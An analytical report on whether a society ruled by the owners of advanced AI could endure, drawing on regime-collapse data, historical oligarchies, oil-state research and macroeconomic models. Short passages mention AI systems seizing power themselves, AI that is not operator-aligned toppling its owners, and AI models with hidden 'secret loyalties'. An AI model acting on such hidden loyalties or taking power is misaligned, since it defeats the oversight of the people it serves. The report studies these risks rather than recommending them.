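# Could a society ruled by the owners of advanced AI last?

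## What a techno-oligarchic society is and what it means for one to last

A techno-oligarchy is rule by a small group whose power comes from owning or controlling advanced AI and the hardware it runs on. No country fits that description in late 2026. People take the idea seriously because rulers have always needed many people to pay taxes, carry weapons and staff offices, and those people could refuse. If machines did most of that work, a small group would need the cooperation of far fewer people, and its rule might survive the troubles that ended earlier regimes. This report is mainly about how long such a group could stay in power, rather than how it would gain power.

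The ruling group consists of the people who can set policy and whom the rest of the population cannot remove through ordinary legal means. Many rich people influence policy, but far fewer are safe from removal, so the second condition is mainly what distinguishes a techno-oligarchy from similar societies.

### Oligarchs, dictators, lobbyists and machines

Writers have used "oligarchy" for almost any small group in charge. Jeffrey Winters, a political scientist at Northwestern University, gave the word a narrower meaning in his 2011 book *Oligarchy*. The legal scholar Cohen (2025) adopts his definition in *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*: oligarchy "refers to the politics of wealth defense by materially endowed actors". An oligarch is someone who has enormous resources and can use them to protect or increase their personal wealth and position. Elites exist in every society and may owe their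 standing to education or office, whereas oligarchs exist only where there are extreme fortunes. Capitalists use money for economic purposes, with political side effects, while oligarchs do the reverse.

According to Winters's magazine article *Oligarchy in the U.S.A*, oligarchs are always people, never corporations, and they must command resources but need not own them personally. An official who controls a state's data centres can therefore be an oligarch, as can a founder who owns them.

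Winters sorts oligarchies by whether the rich use force themselves and whether they rule through shared institutions or personal power. Medieval lords with castles and private armies were warring oligarchs. The great families of the Roman Republic governed collectively as a ruling oligarchy. In a sultanistic oligarchy, such as Suharto's Indonesia, one man holds the means of force and protects the other oligarchs' fortunes in return for their support. In a civil oligarchy, the rich have given up their weapons and rely on courts and police to guard their property, so they can concentrate on keeping taxes low. Winters classes the United States as a civil oligarchy.

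A reviewer for the French journal La Vie des idées objected to that last step. If successful lobbying against taxes makes a country an oligarchy, the reviewer argued, then nearly every country with rich people is one, and "oligarchic elements" would be a fairer description. For the question of whether such a society could last, the reviewer is right. Winters grants that American democracy is not a sham, because on many issues the very rich disagree with one another or don't much care. Voters can still remove a government that lobbyists try to influence. Cohen distinguishes ordinary capture of regulators, which protects a firm's profits, from the efforts of the technology oligarchs she studies, who are trying to rebuild public finance and administration in forms they can control directly. That kind of influence becomes rule once it extends to the procedures everyone else could use to remove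 the oligarchs.

A techno-oligarchy differs from a one-person dictatorship because its rulers must share power, bargain with one another and watch one another. If one of them gained sole command of the AI, the society would become a dictatorship. A techno-oligarchy also differs from rule by AI itself. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, treats people who seize power with AI separately from AI systems that seize it for themselves, though it notes that much the same mechanisms could serve both. The owners rule if their aims prevail when they conflict with the AI's. This may be hard to observe, because a council that approves everything its AI advisers recommend looks the same from outside whether the council or the AI is in charge.

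### Three forms

Owners might steer an elected government. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of six essays, describes a partial example. Technology oligarchs gave nearly $400 million to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. Elon Musk then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff, according to court documents, gained the ability to read and alter Treasury code that controls payments for Medicaid, social security and tax refunds. Someone with that access could stop payments that Congress had approved, without persuading any of its members. Many technology founders can spend so freely on politics because their shares carry extra votes, which makes it hard for ordinary shareholders to remove them. Yet Musk left the government in May 2025 after a public quarrel with the president, while protesters were boycotting Tesla. By the definition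 above, he was a very powerful adviser and not a member of a ruling group.

The state and the AI industry might instead merge. In January 2025 Sam Altman appeared at the White House to launch Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure programme, and two of the essayists, Taggart and Schindler, read such projects as evidence that the state is drawing technology firms into its own strategy. The merger goes much further in a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours. Fearing China, the US government places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. The leading company takes three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger between the two biggest companies, the council's economic models predict collapse, and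 the attempt fails. Elections continue throughout, and by 2035 the executives could take over openly but have no reason to, because their systems already draft the proposals and evaluate the options.

Finally, companies might govern directly. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology firms that bought at least 78 square miles and invested $1 billion set their own taxes and run their own schools and courts. Public reaction was hostile and the governor soon backed down. Praxis, a venture that wants to found new self-governing territories, tried to buy Greenland and failed. The historical model is the East India Company, which ruled territory and kept its own army. Atal points out that today's would-be company rulers have no armies and rely on existing states to turn their property into territory. This form is the furthest of the three from existing, and a company town without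 its own armed force lasts only as long as the surrounding state allows it.

### What counts as lasting

"The regime lasted fifty years" can mean that the same people stayed in power, that the structure survived a change of people, or that the structure had become permanent. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

Suharto fell in Indonesia and Ferdinand Marcos fell in the Philippines, and both countries became electoral democracies with a lively press. But Winters, quoted in La Vie des idées, found that the oligarchs had thoroughly captured the new electoral systems. These cases count as two collapses if lasting means that the ruler stays in power, but possibly none if it means that the oligarchic structure survives.

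Companies raise the same problem. Daniel Drezner, another contributor to the collection by Atal and colleagues, notes that none of the ten largest corporations of 1980 by market value was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one of the ten from 2000 was. Eight of the ten largest national economies of 1980 were still in the top ten, as were all ten from 2000. If this pattern holds, the leading firms in a techno-oligarchy would be much less durable than the state they worked through.

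Permanence is a far stronger claim. It is usually called lock-in, which means that some important feature of society becomes very unlikely ever to change. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes lock-in in its definition of the worst outcome, an order that no one can meaningfully contest or reverse. An oligarchy could do enormous harm for a century without meeting that standard.

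### The arithmetic of survival

Let *h* be the yearly risk of collapse, the chance that an order still standing at the start of a year falls during it. The order gets through any one year with probability 1 − *h*. If *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years is that number multiplied by itself *T* times:

(1 − *h*)^*T*

Suppose a military coup, a popular revolt, a split among the rulers, a lost war and a failed succession each have an independent 1% chance per year of bringing the order down. The order has to avoid all five to survive, so its yearly risk of falling is about 5%, and its chance of lasting 50 years is about 8%. If AI removed three of these causes, the yearly risk would drop to about 2%, and the chance of lasting 50 years would rise to about 36%.

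| Yearly risk of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured such risks for a society run with advanced AI, and the historical record of collapse is only a rough guide to them. But the arithmetic shows how much an argument for durability has to prove. Even if the rulers abolished three of the five causes, the order would still more likely than not fall within 50 years. To have at least an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a combined yearly risk of no more than about 1.4%. AI may also bring new dangers, such as reliance on machines that fail. One new cause at 1% a year would lower the chance of lasting 50 years from 36% to about 22%.

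A constant, known risk is a simplification, and relaxing it improves the rulers' odds in two ways. First, uncertainty about *h* raises the chance of a very long run. Suppose the true annual risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. The chance of lasting 50 years is the average of the two survival chances, 8% and 95%, or about 51%. Using the average risk of 2.55% instead would give only 27%. Second, the risk may shrink as the rulers settle in. Under a constant 5% risk, the order is certain to fall eventually, but if the risk starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the order has a 47% chance of never falling. A case for permanence must therefore show that the risk keeps shrinking towards zero, not just that it is low today.

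The answer also depends on what "lasting" means. A ruler's death counts as a collapse if lasting means that the same people stay in power, but it may not matter if lasting means that the structure survives.

### Assumptions about the AI

People who disagree about the durability of a techno-oligarchy are often picturing different machines.

One difference is how capable the AI is. The most capable case is labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid work at least as well and as cheaply as people. With anything less, rulers still need many human staff. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If AI can do office work but cannot repair a power line or guard a building, many workers could still refuse to cooperate.

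Another is whether the AI is operator-aligned, which means that it reliably does what the people in charge of it intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A small group can hand over policing or administration to operator-aligned AI without worrying about disobedience. If the AI is not operator-aligned, it could bring the group down itself. An intermediate case is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master.

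The last is whether one group controls the best AI or several do. A single group could gain control if AI that improves AI gave one developer a runaway lead. 80,000 Hours also lists reasons that might not happen: the feedback could die out, competition could keep strong models available to customers, and performance could depend less on the most expensive training runs over time.

Stead and Hobbs describe several ways in which AI could entrench a ruling group, each of which depends on a different assumption. Leaders could do without the generals and officials who might have deposed them, but only if the AI is loyal. Ordinary people would lose their leverage as workers and soldiers if AI were very capable. Foreign and commercial challengers would fall too far behind to threaten the rulers, provided one side keeps its lead. Expecting all of these at once requires assuming a great deal about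 the technology.

### Chips, computing capacity, models and wealth in late 2026

AI chipmaking is the most concentrated part of the industry. Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. In November Nvidia reported quarterly data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

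Ownership of computing capacity is also concentrated, though less so. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure is approximate because the data miss some owners. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022. The biggest cloud companies are on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

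The companies that build the leading AI models often don't own the machines they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of five developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing capacity probably goes to users other than these five. At present, then, no single company controls the whole chain from chip to model, so a group that wanted to rule would have to unite several companies or subdue them.

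Personal fortunes have grown with the industry. *Ілон Маск знову очолив список найбагатших американців за версією Forbes* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the combined wealth of the 400 richest Americans on the Forbes list reached $8 trillion in September, up from $6.6 trillion a year earlier. The top ten hold about $3 trillion, and nine of them made their money largely in technology. Musk has $908 billion, twice as much as a year before. More than ten of the 34 newcomers to the list are AI entrepreneurs. Most of these fortunes consist of company shares, which have value only while courts and police uphold the owner's claim to them, so in Winters's terms their holders are still civil oligarchs.

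## How oligarchies and dictatorships have ended

Any estimate of how long a techno-oligarchy would last has to start from regimes that have already existed. Political scientists have counted the falls of dictators since 1946 in some detail. No comparable count exists for oligarchies, so the evidence about them comes mostly from individual cases.

### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik lists 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means. He leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, so most of these leaders left against their will. They make up roughly two thirds of the period's dictators. Svolik could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

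| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

"Coup" here means a leader's removal by insiders, who can come from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the forces of repression. The term therefore covers Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 as well as the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. Coups remain the most common way for dictators to leave power even when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded.

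Even the uprisings depended a good deal on insiders. In December 1989 a crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ordered his security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across Romania, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and a firing squad shot him after a brief military trial. He might well have survived if the soldiers had kept obeying him.

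### Leaders, regimes and elites

A regime can survive the fall of its dictator. After Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from the same inner circle, took over. The same leadership group continued to rule under much the same rules.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, count the two events separately. They define a regime by the basic rules, formal or informal, that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy. A regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when a different group seizes power by force, or when the rulers themselves change the rules about who can lead. By this definition, countries with more than a million people had 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010.

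Leaders lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them. Regimes lasted about twice as long, with a median of 14 years. If the risk of collapse were constant, a regime would have about a 5% chance of collapsing each year and an 8% chance of lasting 50 years.

Some types of dictatorship have lasted much longer than others. About 2% of monarchies failed each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes, in which officers rule collectively and can restrain their leader. Military regimes changed leaders even more often. Personalist dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, usually fell with him. Military and personalist regimes together lasted a median of only eight years, while regimes run by a dominant party lasted much longer.

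None of these types is a techno-oligarchy. The data set has a category called oligarchy, but it means a country with competitive elections in which most people cannot vote, such as South Africa before 1994. The nearest comparisons are probably royal families and military juntas, since both are small groups that share power to some extent. Royal families have the best survival record in the data and juntas have a very poor one, so the size of a ruling group is a poor guide to how long it will last.

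When a regime ends, rule by a few often continues. Only about 45% of leadership changes brought down the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. In Iran, a clerical regime replaced the monarchy in 1979 with no democratic period in between. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy is 23 or 28 years, depending on the definition of democracy used. Even these figures understate how long elites last, since oligarchs in Indonesia and the Philippines outlasted the dictatorships there.

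These figures also depend on how much change counts as a new regime. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) count smaller changes, and they find 925 regimes in the same countries and years in which Geddes and colleagues find 487, democracies included. For example, Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, whereas Djuve and colleagues split it at the Allied invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953.

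Their own data cover more than 1,900 regimes, democratic and autocratic, from 1789 to 2016. Coups are again the most common ending, followed by changes that the rulers themselves directed. About 20% of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, compared with 1% to 5% a year between 1880 and the First World War. A regime's chances of survival thus depend partly on what is happening to its neighbours.

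### Venice, 1297 to 1797

Venice is the best-known example of an oligarchy that lasted. In the thirteenth century, newcomers could still join its Great Council, which chose the city's officials and made its laws. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, examined 8,178 names on membership lists from 1261 to 1296. By the end of that period, families with no seats at the start held 13% of the seats, and most of these families had grown rich in long-distance trade. Of the 162 families with seats at the start, 47 no longer had any.

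The established families fought back. In February 1297 the council voted to make re-election almost automatic for recent members and much harder for everyone else. By 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had sat in the council could join it. By the early 1330s the nobles had also shut most commoners out of the most profitable trade.

The Venetian closure nearly failed early on. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono and 11 associates forced their way into the council chamber while armed supporters waited in the square. Someone had overheard the plot, and the authorities executed all 12 that night. In June 1310 two groups of rebels marched on St Mark's Square, but a defector had revealed their plan the night before and a storm cut communication between them. Historians disagree about whether the rebels were fighting the closure or pursuing family feuds, but without the storm they might have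 ended the Venetian oligarchy after 13 years.

Venice's nobles survived by using both force and concessions. Weeks after the 1310 revolt they set up the Council of Ten, a secret body that had its own police by 1319 and became the centre of repression. They also gave seats on the Great Council to many of the people most likely to lead a revolt. The Great Council grew from about 415 members in the 1290s to about 950 in 1323, and then closed to newcomers. When Doge Falier, the head of state, tried to overthrow the council in 1355, the Ten quickly stopped him. Venice never again saw internal violence on the scale of those first decades.

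Venice's later troubles developed more slowly. Davis (1962), in *The Decline of the Venetian Nobility as a Ruling Class*, describes how the nobles became poorer and fewer until the government ran short of men to fill its offices. In the seventeenth century, they admitted 125 more families to the nobility. Raines (1991), in *Power or exclusive noble rights*, explains that they presented this as a reward for service because they believed nobility was inborn and did not want to concede that outsiders could acquire it.

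Napoleon brought down the Venetian republic in 1797. His army had overrun the mainland, but the city still had a fleet, its lagoon defences and loyal troops from Dalmatia. The nobles feared their own people as well as the French, and they sent the Dalmatians home. On 12 May, while the council was meeting, the departing soldiers fired a salute, and the members mistook it for the start of a revolt. Although they lacked a quorum, they voted 512 to 20 to abolish the republic. The crowd outside then rioted in support of the republic.

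Historians disagree about whether Venice was already failing. *The Political, Economic, and Military Decline of Venice Leading Up to 1797* (FitzSimons, 2013) describes a long decay. The historian David Laven points out that many French and Venetian writers soon after the fall thought the state had kept its economic and administrative energy. Napoleon abolished dozens of states, so a healthier Venice might have fallen too.

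### The late Roman Republic

Rome's ruling families destroyed their own system. They shared power through annual elections and temporary military commands, which worked only as long as no commander used an army against the others. From 107 BC Gaius Marius recruited soldiers who owned no property, and over the following decades soldiers came to rely on their general to get them land when they left the army. Historians argue about how much Marius changed, but the danger was clear by 88 BC, when Sulla's rivals transferred his command to Marius and Sulla marched on Rome. All but one of his senior officers deserted him, but the ordinary soldiers followed him.

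Julius Caesar did much the same in 49 BC, when his enemies in the Senate tried to take away his command. He won the civil war and became dictator for life. In 44 BC a group of senators murdered him, hoping to restore shared rule, but more civil war followed. Caesar's heir Octavian and his allies had hundreds of wealthy opponents killed, then fought each other. After 31 BC Octavian, later called Augustus, controlled all the legions.

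Rome's oligarchy ended under Augustus. Many rich families kept their estates and the Senate went on meeting, but neither decided who ruled any longer. This was possible because soldiers put their commander before the state. AI that obeyed one owner in the same way would give that owner the same means of taking power from the rest.

### The American Gilded Age

In the late nineteenth century, the owners of American railways, oil, steel and banks built enormous fortunes and had great influence over government. State legislatures, many of them open to bribery, chose the members of the US Senate. In 1895 the Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax. When strikers at the Homestead steelworks in Pennsylvania fought off the company's hired guards in 1892, the governor sent in the state militia.

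Over the next two decades the owners lost many of these advantages without a revolution. During a coal strike in 1902, President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to have the army run the mines, and the owners accepted arbitration. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of a railway combine in 1904 and of Standard Oil in 1911. In 1913 two constitutional amendments permitted a federal income tax and let voters elect senators directly. The top rate of income tax rose from 7% that year to 77% by 1918, mainly because of the First World War.

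The reforms were limited. Standard Oil's founder, John D. Rockefeller, grew richer after the break-up because shares in the successor companies rose. Wealth stayed highly concentrated until the Depression and the Second World War.

The owners were also never a ruling group in the sense used here. Voters could replace the politicians the owners influenced, and the owners depended on public officials for most of the force they used. The episode is therefore good evidence that a democracy can curb very rich people while its elections still work, but we can't infer much from it about what happens once elections stop working. Even with working elections, the reforms required some leverage from workers. The miners had it in 1902 because the country needed coal before winter.

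### Six causes of collapse

Most collapses had more than one cause, but in nearly all of them the outcome depended on whether particular people kept cooperating.

| Cause | Examples | Whose choices mattered | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Khrushchev, the Roman Republic | Fellow rulers, officers, soldiers, officials | Fewer people able to disobey, but rivals remain |
| Mass revolt | Ceaușescu, the 1310 rising in Venice | Crowds, and soldiers who refuse to shoot | Machines might not refuse |
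| Foreign force | Venice in 1797, Saddam Hussein | Foreign rulers and both sides' troops | Depends on who has the better AI |
| Succession | Personalist regimes that end with their leader | Heirs, and the officials who must accept them | Loyal machines might outlast a ruler |
| Economic failure | Romania's shortages in the 1980s | Workers, taxpayers and paid supporters | Less need for workers, more for machines |
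| Voluntary reform | The Gilded Age, juntas that hand over power | Voters, judges, strikers and the rulers themselves | Strikes lose force, but rulers can still choose to leave |

Svolik's figures give a rough upper limit on how much AI could help a ruler. Coups, uprisings and resignations under public pressure account for 267 of the 303 irregular exits. If AI prevented all of them and nothing else changed, a leader's risk of irregular removal would fall by about 88%. The real gain would be smaller, because many insiders are fellow rulers rather than servants whom a machine could replace. In a techno-oligarchy, some of these fellow rulers would control part of the AI.

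Economic failure usually ends regimes by triggering one of the other causes. Djuve and colleagues find that regimes break down more often when incomes are low and growth is slow or negative, and that poverty is especially linked to popular uprisings. A society with labour-replacing AI would probably be very rich, which should help its rulers if this pattern holds. But Djuve and colleagues also find that regimes mixing democratic and autocratic features are less stable than full democracies or full autocracies, so ruling from behind an elected government could be risky for the owners.

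How a regime ends affects what follows. Nearly three quarters of the autocratic regimes that ended without coercion were followed by democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of those ended by force. Rulers are more likely to leave peacefully if they expect to be safe afterwards. Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of personalist dictators ended up in exile, in prison or dead after losing power, against 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Dominant-party leaders had an 80% chance of avoiding all three if democracy followed, but only 36% if a new dictatorship did. Technology owners who could keep their liberty and some of their money would have more reason to negotiate than a dictator who expected to be executed.

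### How far the past is a guide

No regime in these data sets had labour-replacing AI, and all depended on soldiers and officials, who could change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that past instability is weak evidence against very stable regimes in the future. The post-1946 record also includes many poor countries with frequent coups, while a techno-oligarchy would more likely arise in a rich country with strong institutions. Both points suggest that a yearly risk of 5% could be too high.

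However, some dictators have escaped the most common danger without AI, by becoming so powerful that their allies could no longer threaten them. They tend to last a long time, but Svolik notes that a foreign invasion brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule, and Stalin died of a stroke. Rulers who no longer fear their allies may also make mistakes that those allies would once have stopped.

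The record is also too short to identify very low risks. Suppose ten regimes of some kind had all survived the 65 years from 1946 to 2010, giving 650 regime-years without a failure. A true risk of nearly 0.5% a year would still produce such a record about one time in 20. Data like these could not distinguish that risk from one of 0.1% a year, even though a regime's chance of lasting a century is roughly 63% at the higher risk and 90% at the lower.

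A regime with the 2% yearly risk of losing power seen in modern monarchies would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of lasting 500 years. Venice's oligarchy lasted that long, so its yearly risk was almost certainly lower for most of its history. The risk seems to have been high for the first 60 years and then to have dropped sharply. A small group can therefore achieve very low risk with human soldiers and clerks. But Venice is famous partly because it lasted, so we can't use it to estimate how many similar oligarchies failed in their first decades.

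## An economy that no longer needs most people's work

If AI replaced most human labour, rulers could pay their soldiers, officials and supporters without relying on everyone else's work. A techno-oligarchy might then escape the pressure from workers and taxpayers that nearly every earlier regime faced, but it might also ruin itself by impoverishing its own customers.

### Why rulers needed workers

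The argument that AI would free rulers from their people has five steps.

1. Rulers need income to pay their supporters and keep up with rival states.
2. Most of that income comes from people's work, and healthy, educated people produce more of it. Schools, clinics and honest courts therefore bring rulers a return.
3. Workers can strike, hide their earnings or leave the country. Preventing all this by force is expensive, so rulers often find it cheaper to offer better wages, public services or votes.
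4. Once AI and robots do the work, a strike costs rulers almost nothing, and a school no longer earns back its cost.
5. Rulers then have no economic reason to offer people anything, and they can save money by taking back what they gave before.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, support the early steps of the argument with the sociologist Charles Tilly's claim that states became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. People influence their society explicitly, such as by voting, and implicitly, because economies and governments run on their labour. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

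The economy could stop needing most people's work without anyone planning it. A company that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, and a severe one, in which AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. Redistributing AI profits would help with the poverty, but it would leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Replacing workers with AI could also end the rule of AI's owners, if companies hand over decisions that are too fast and complex for anyone to check.

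Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, or because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. They disagree with the usual reply that some jobs are safe because customers prefer a human. Most parents would rather have a human teacher for their children, for instance, but Drago and Laine argue that this preference won't matter if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools. They expect governments to live on taxes from AI companies rather than from people. Corporate taxes supplied only 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, so a large rise in that figure would be an early sign of this change.

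The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks the main danger is that the rich could leave the shared economy altogether. Feudal lords exploited their peasants but still needed them to grow food and run the estates. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. Before the conversion, the family sells cars and pays cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes the profits, wages and purchases. Afterwards, there are no sales or wages left to tax. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, and complete self-sufficiency does seem far-fetched, because no family could make its own advanced chips. But a few hundred owners who traded only with one another could come much closer to self-sufficiency.

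This does not prove that rulers would abandon their people. Some might keep paying for schools out of conviction or habit, and Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions change slowly. The argument about whether such a society could last requires only that rulers could stop paying without losing their income.

No longer needing most people's work might make the owners of AI only somewhat safer. Popular uprisings and resignations under public pressure together account for about a fifth of the irregular exits in Svolik's data on dictators. Even if all of these had depended on workers' economic leverage, removing that leverage would have prevented only that fifth. Most of the rest were coups by insiders, which AI would have to prevent in some other way. The owners may also still fear revolt, since people whose work has no economic value can still riot.

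### What oil states show

Rentier states, which are funded by income from a resource such as oil rather than by taxes on their people's work, are the closest existing test of the argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other factors. He suggested three reasons: low taxes and generous spending weaken demands for representation, oil money pays for security forces, and people in oil economies are slower to move into the kinds of work and education that help them organise.

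Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because weak institutions may themselves cause dependence on oil by keeping other industries from developing. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests higher resource income was associated with slightly more democracy.

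Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that looking at the long period as a whole hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and began to collect it themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil made transitions to democracy less likely only after this change. Their explanation is plausible, and it implies that a resource helps a ruler only if the ruler controls the income. A government whose AI companies could move their profits abroad would be more like the government of an oil state in the 1950s than Saudi Arabia's today.

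Oil money does not guarantee stability either. Ross's later book, *The Oil Curse* (2012), reports that oil states in the developing world were 50% more likely than others to be autocracies, but also more than twice as likely to have civil wars. When a small group can seize income, other groups have a reason to fight for it.

Rulers with similar resource incomes have treated their people differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand. Both men ruled for more than four decades.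 Generosity may have helped Qaboos, who had faced a rebellion early in his reign, but Obiang's survival shows that a ruler with enough income can neglect most of the population for decades.

Norway is the standard example of a country that avoided these problems. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points out that the country already had a stable democracy, an effective civil service and little corruption when it found oil. This fits research by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine also cite, showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The pattern is encouraging for democracies that acquire labour-replacing AI while their elections still work, but less so for people already living under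 a techno-oligarchy.

Norway is also a weaker test than it looks, because oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue. Most Norwegians work in other industries and pay tax on their wages, so they kept the leverage that labour-replacing AI would take away. Even Saudi Arabia needs soldiers, engineers and civil servants, many of them foreigners. Drago and Laine therefore expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, especially since it would replace officials as well as workers and would not run out. But chips soon become obsolete and need replacing, whereas an oil field keeps its value for decades. Oil states can also sell to customers abroad, but if AI impoverished workers everywhere, its owners would have to find customers other than workers.

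### Who would buy the products

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and most consumers live on wages. If companies replaced their workers, they would also lose their customers. Some people conclude that an economy run for a few owners would soon collapse.

Suppose firms can produce goods worth 100 a year. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it. Owners receive the other 40, spend 15 on themselves and invest 25 in new machines. Total spending is 100, so firms sell everything they make.

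AI then cuts the workers' share of income from 60% to 30%, while the owners go on spending 15 and investing 25. If firms still produced 100, workers would earn 30 and total spending would be only 70. Firms therefore cut production, which reduces wages and spending again. The decline stops when sales reach about 57, with workers earning 17 and owners earning 40. The owners' share of income has risen from 40% to 70%, but they earn the same amount as before. Workers can only spend what the firms paid them, so the owners as a group earn only as much as they spend and invest.

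The slump is avoidable if someone else buys what the workers no longer can.

| Situation | Workers' spending | Owners' consumption | Investment | State purchases | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Wage share halves, owners spend as before | 17 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 57 |
| Owners invest much more | 30 | 15 | 55 | 0 | 100 |
| State taxes owners and spends the money | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
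| No wages at all | 0 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 100 |

In the last row, the economy runs at full capacity with no paid workers. Owners receive all 100, pay 25 in tax, consume 30 and invest 45. Payments to the population could also fill the gap, but they aren't needed here.

It is unclear whether owners would spend so much. Companies normally build factories because they expect to sell the products, so an investment boom cannot last unless someone wants what the machines make. Drago and Laine suggest that rich people might want to colonise Mars or excavate the oceans, and that states will always want security. State demand can be very large. During the Second World War, the US government bought more than 40% of everything the country produced. Medieval lords lived for centuries off peasants who bought almost nothing from them.

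The switch could still hurt many owners. A café chain has little to sell to people building a Mars colony, and a factory that makes cheap shoes can't quickly start making rocket parts. Landlords, energy companies and chipmakers would gain while firms that serve ordinary households failed. Losing mass demand is therefore more likely to ruin some of the rich than all of them.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models the transition. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while rich owners like accumulating wealth for its own sake. Advances in AI let firms automate more tasks, which raises productivity but moves income from workers to owners. If the central bank does nothing, spending falls, and firms invest less because they expect weak sales. The economy then enters a slump with high unemployment, even though it could produce more than before.

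If the central bank instead cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the same technology causes a boom, driven at first by investment. Later even the workers consume more, because their smaller share comes from a much larger total. Two things could prevent this. In the early years real wages have to fall, and since employers rarely cut pay, that happens through inflation, which central banks dislike. Later, the interest rate needed for full employment may be below zero. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, but they recommend employment subsidies to help with both problems.

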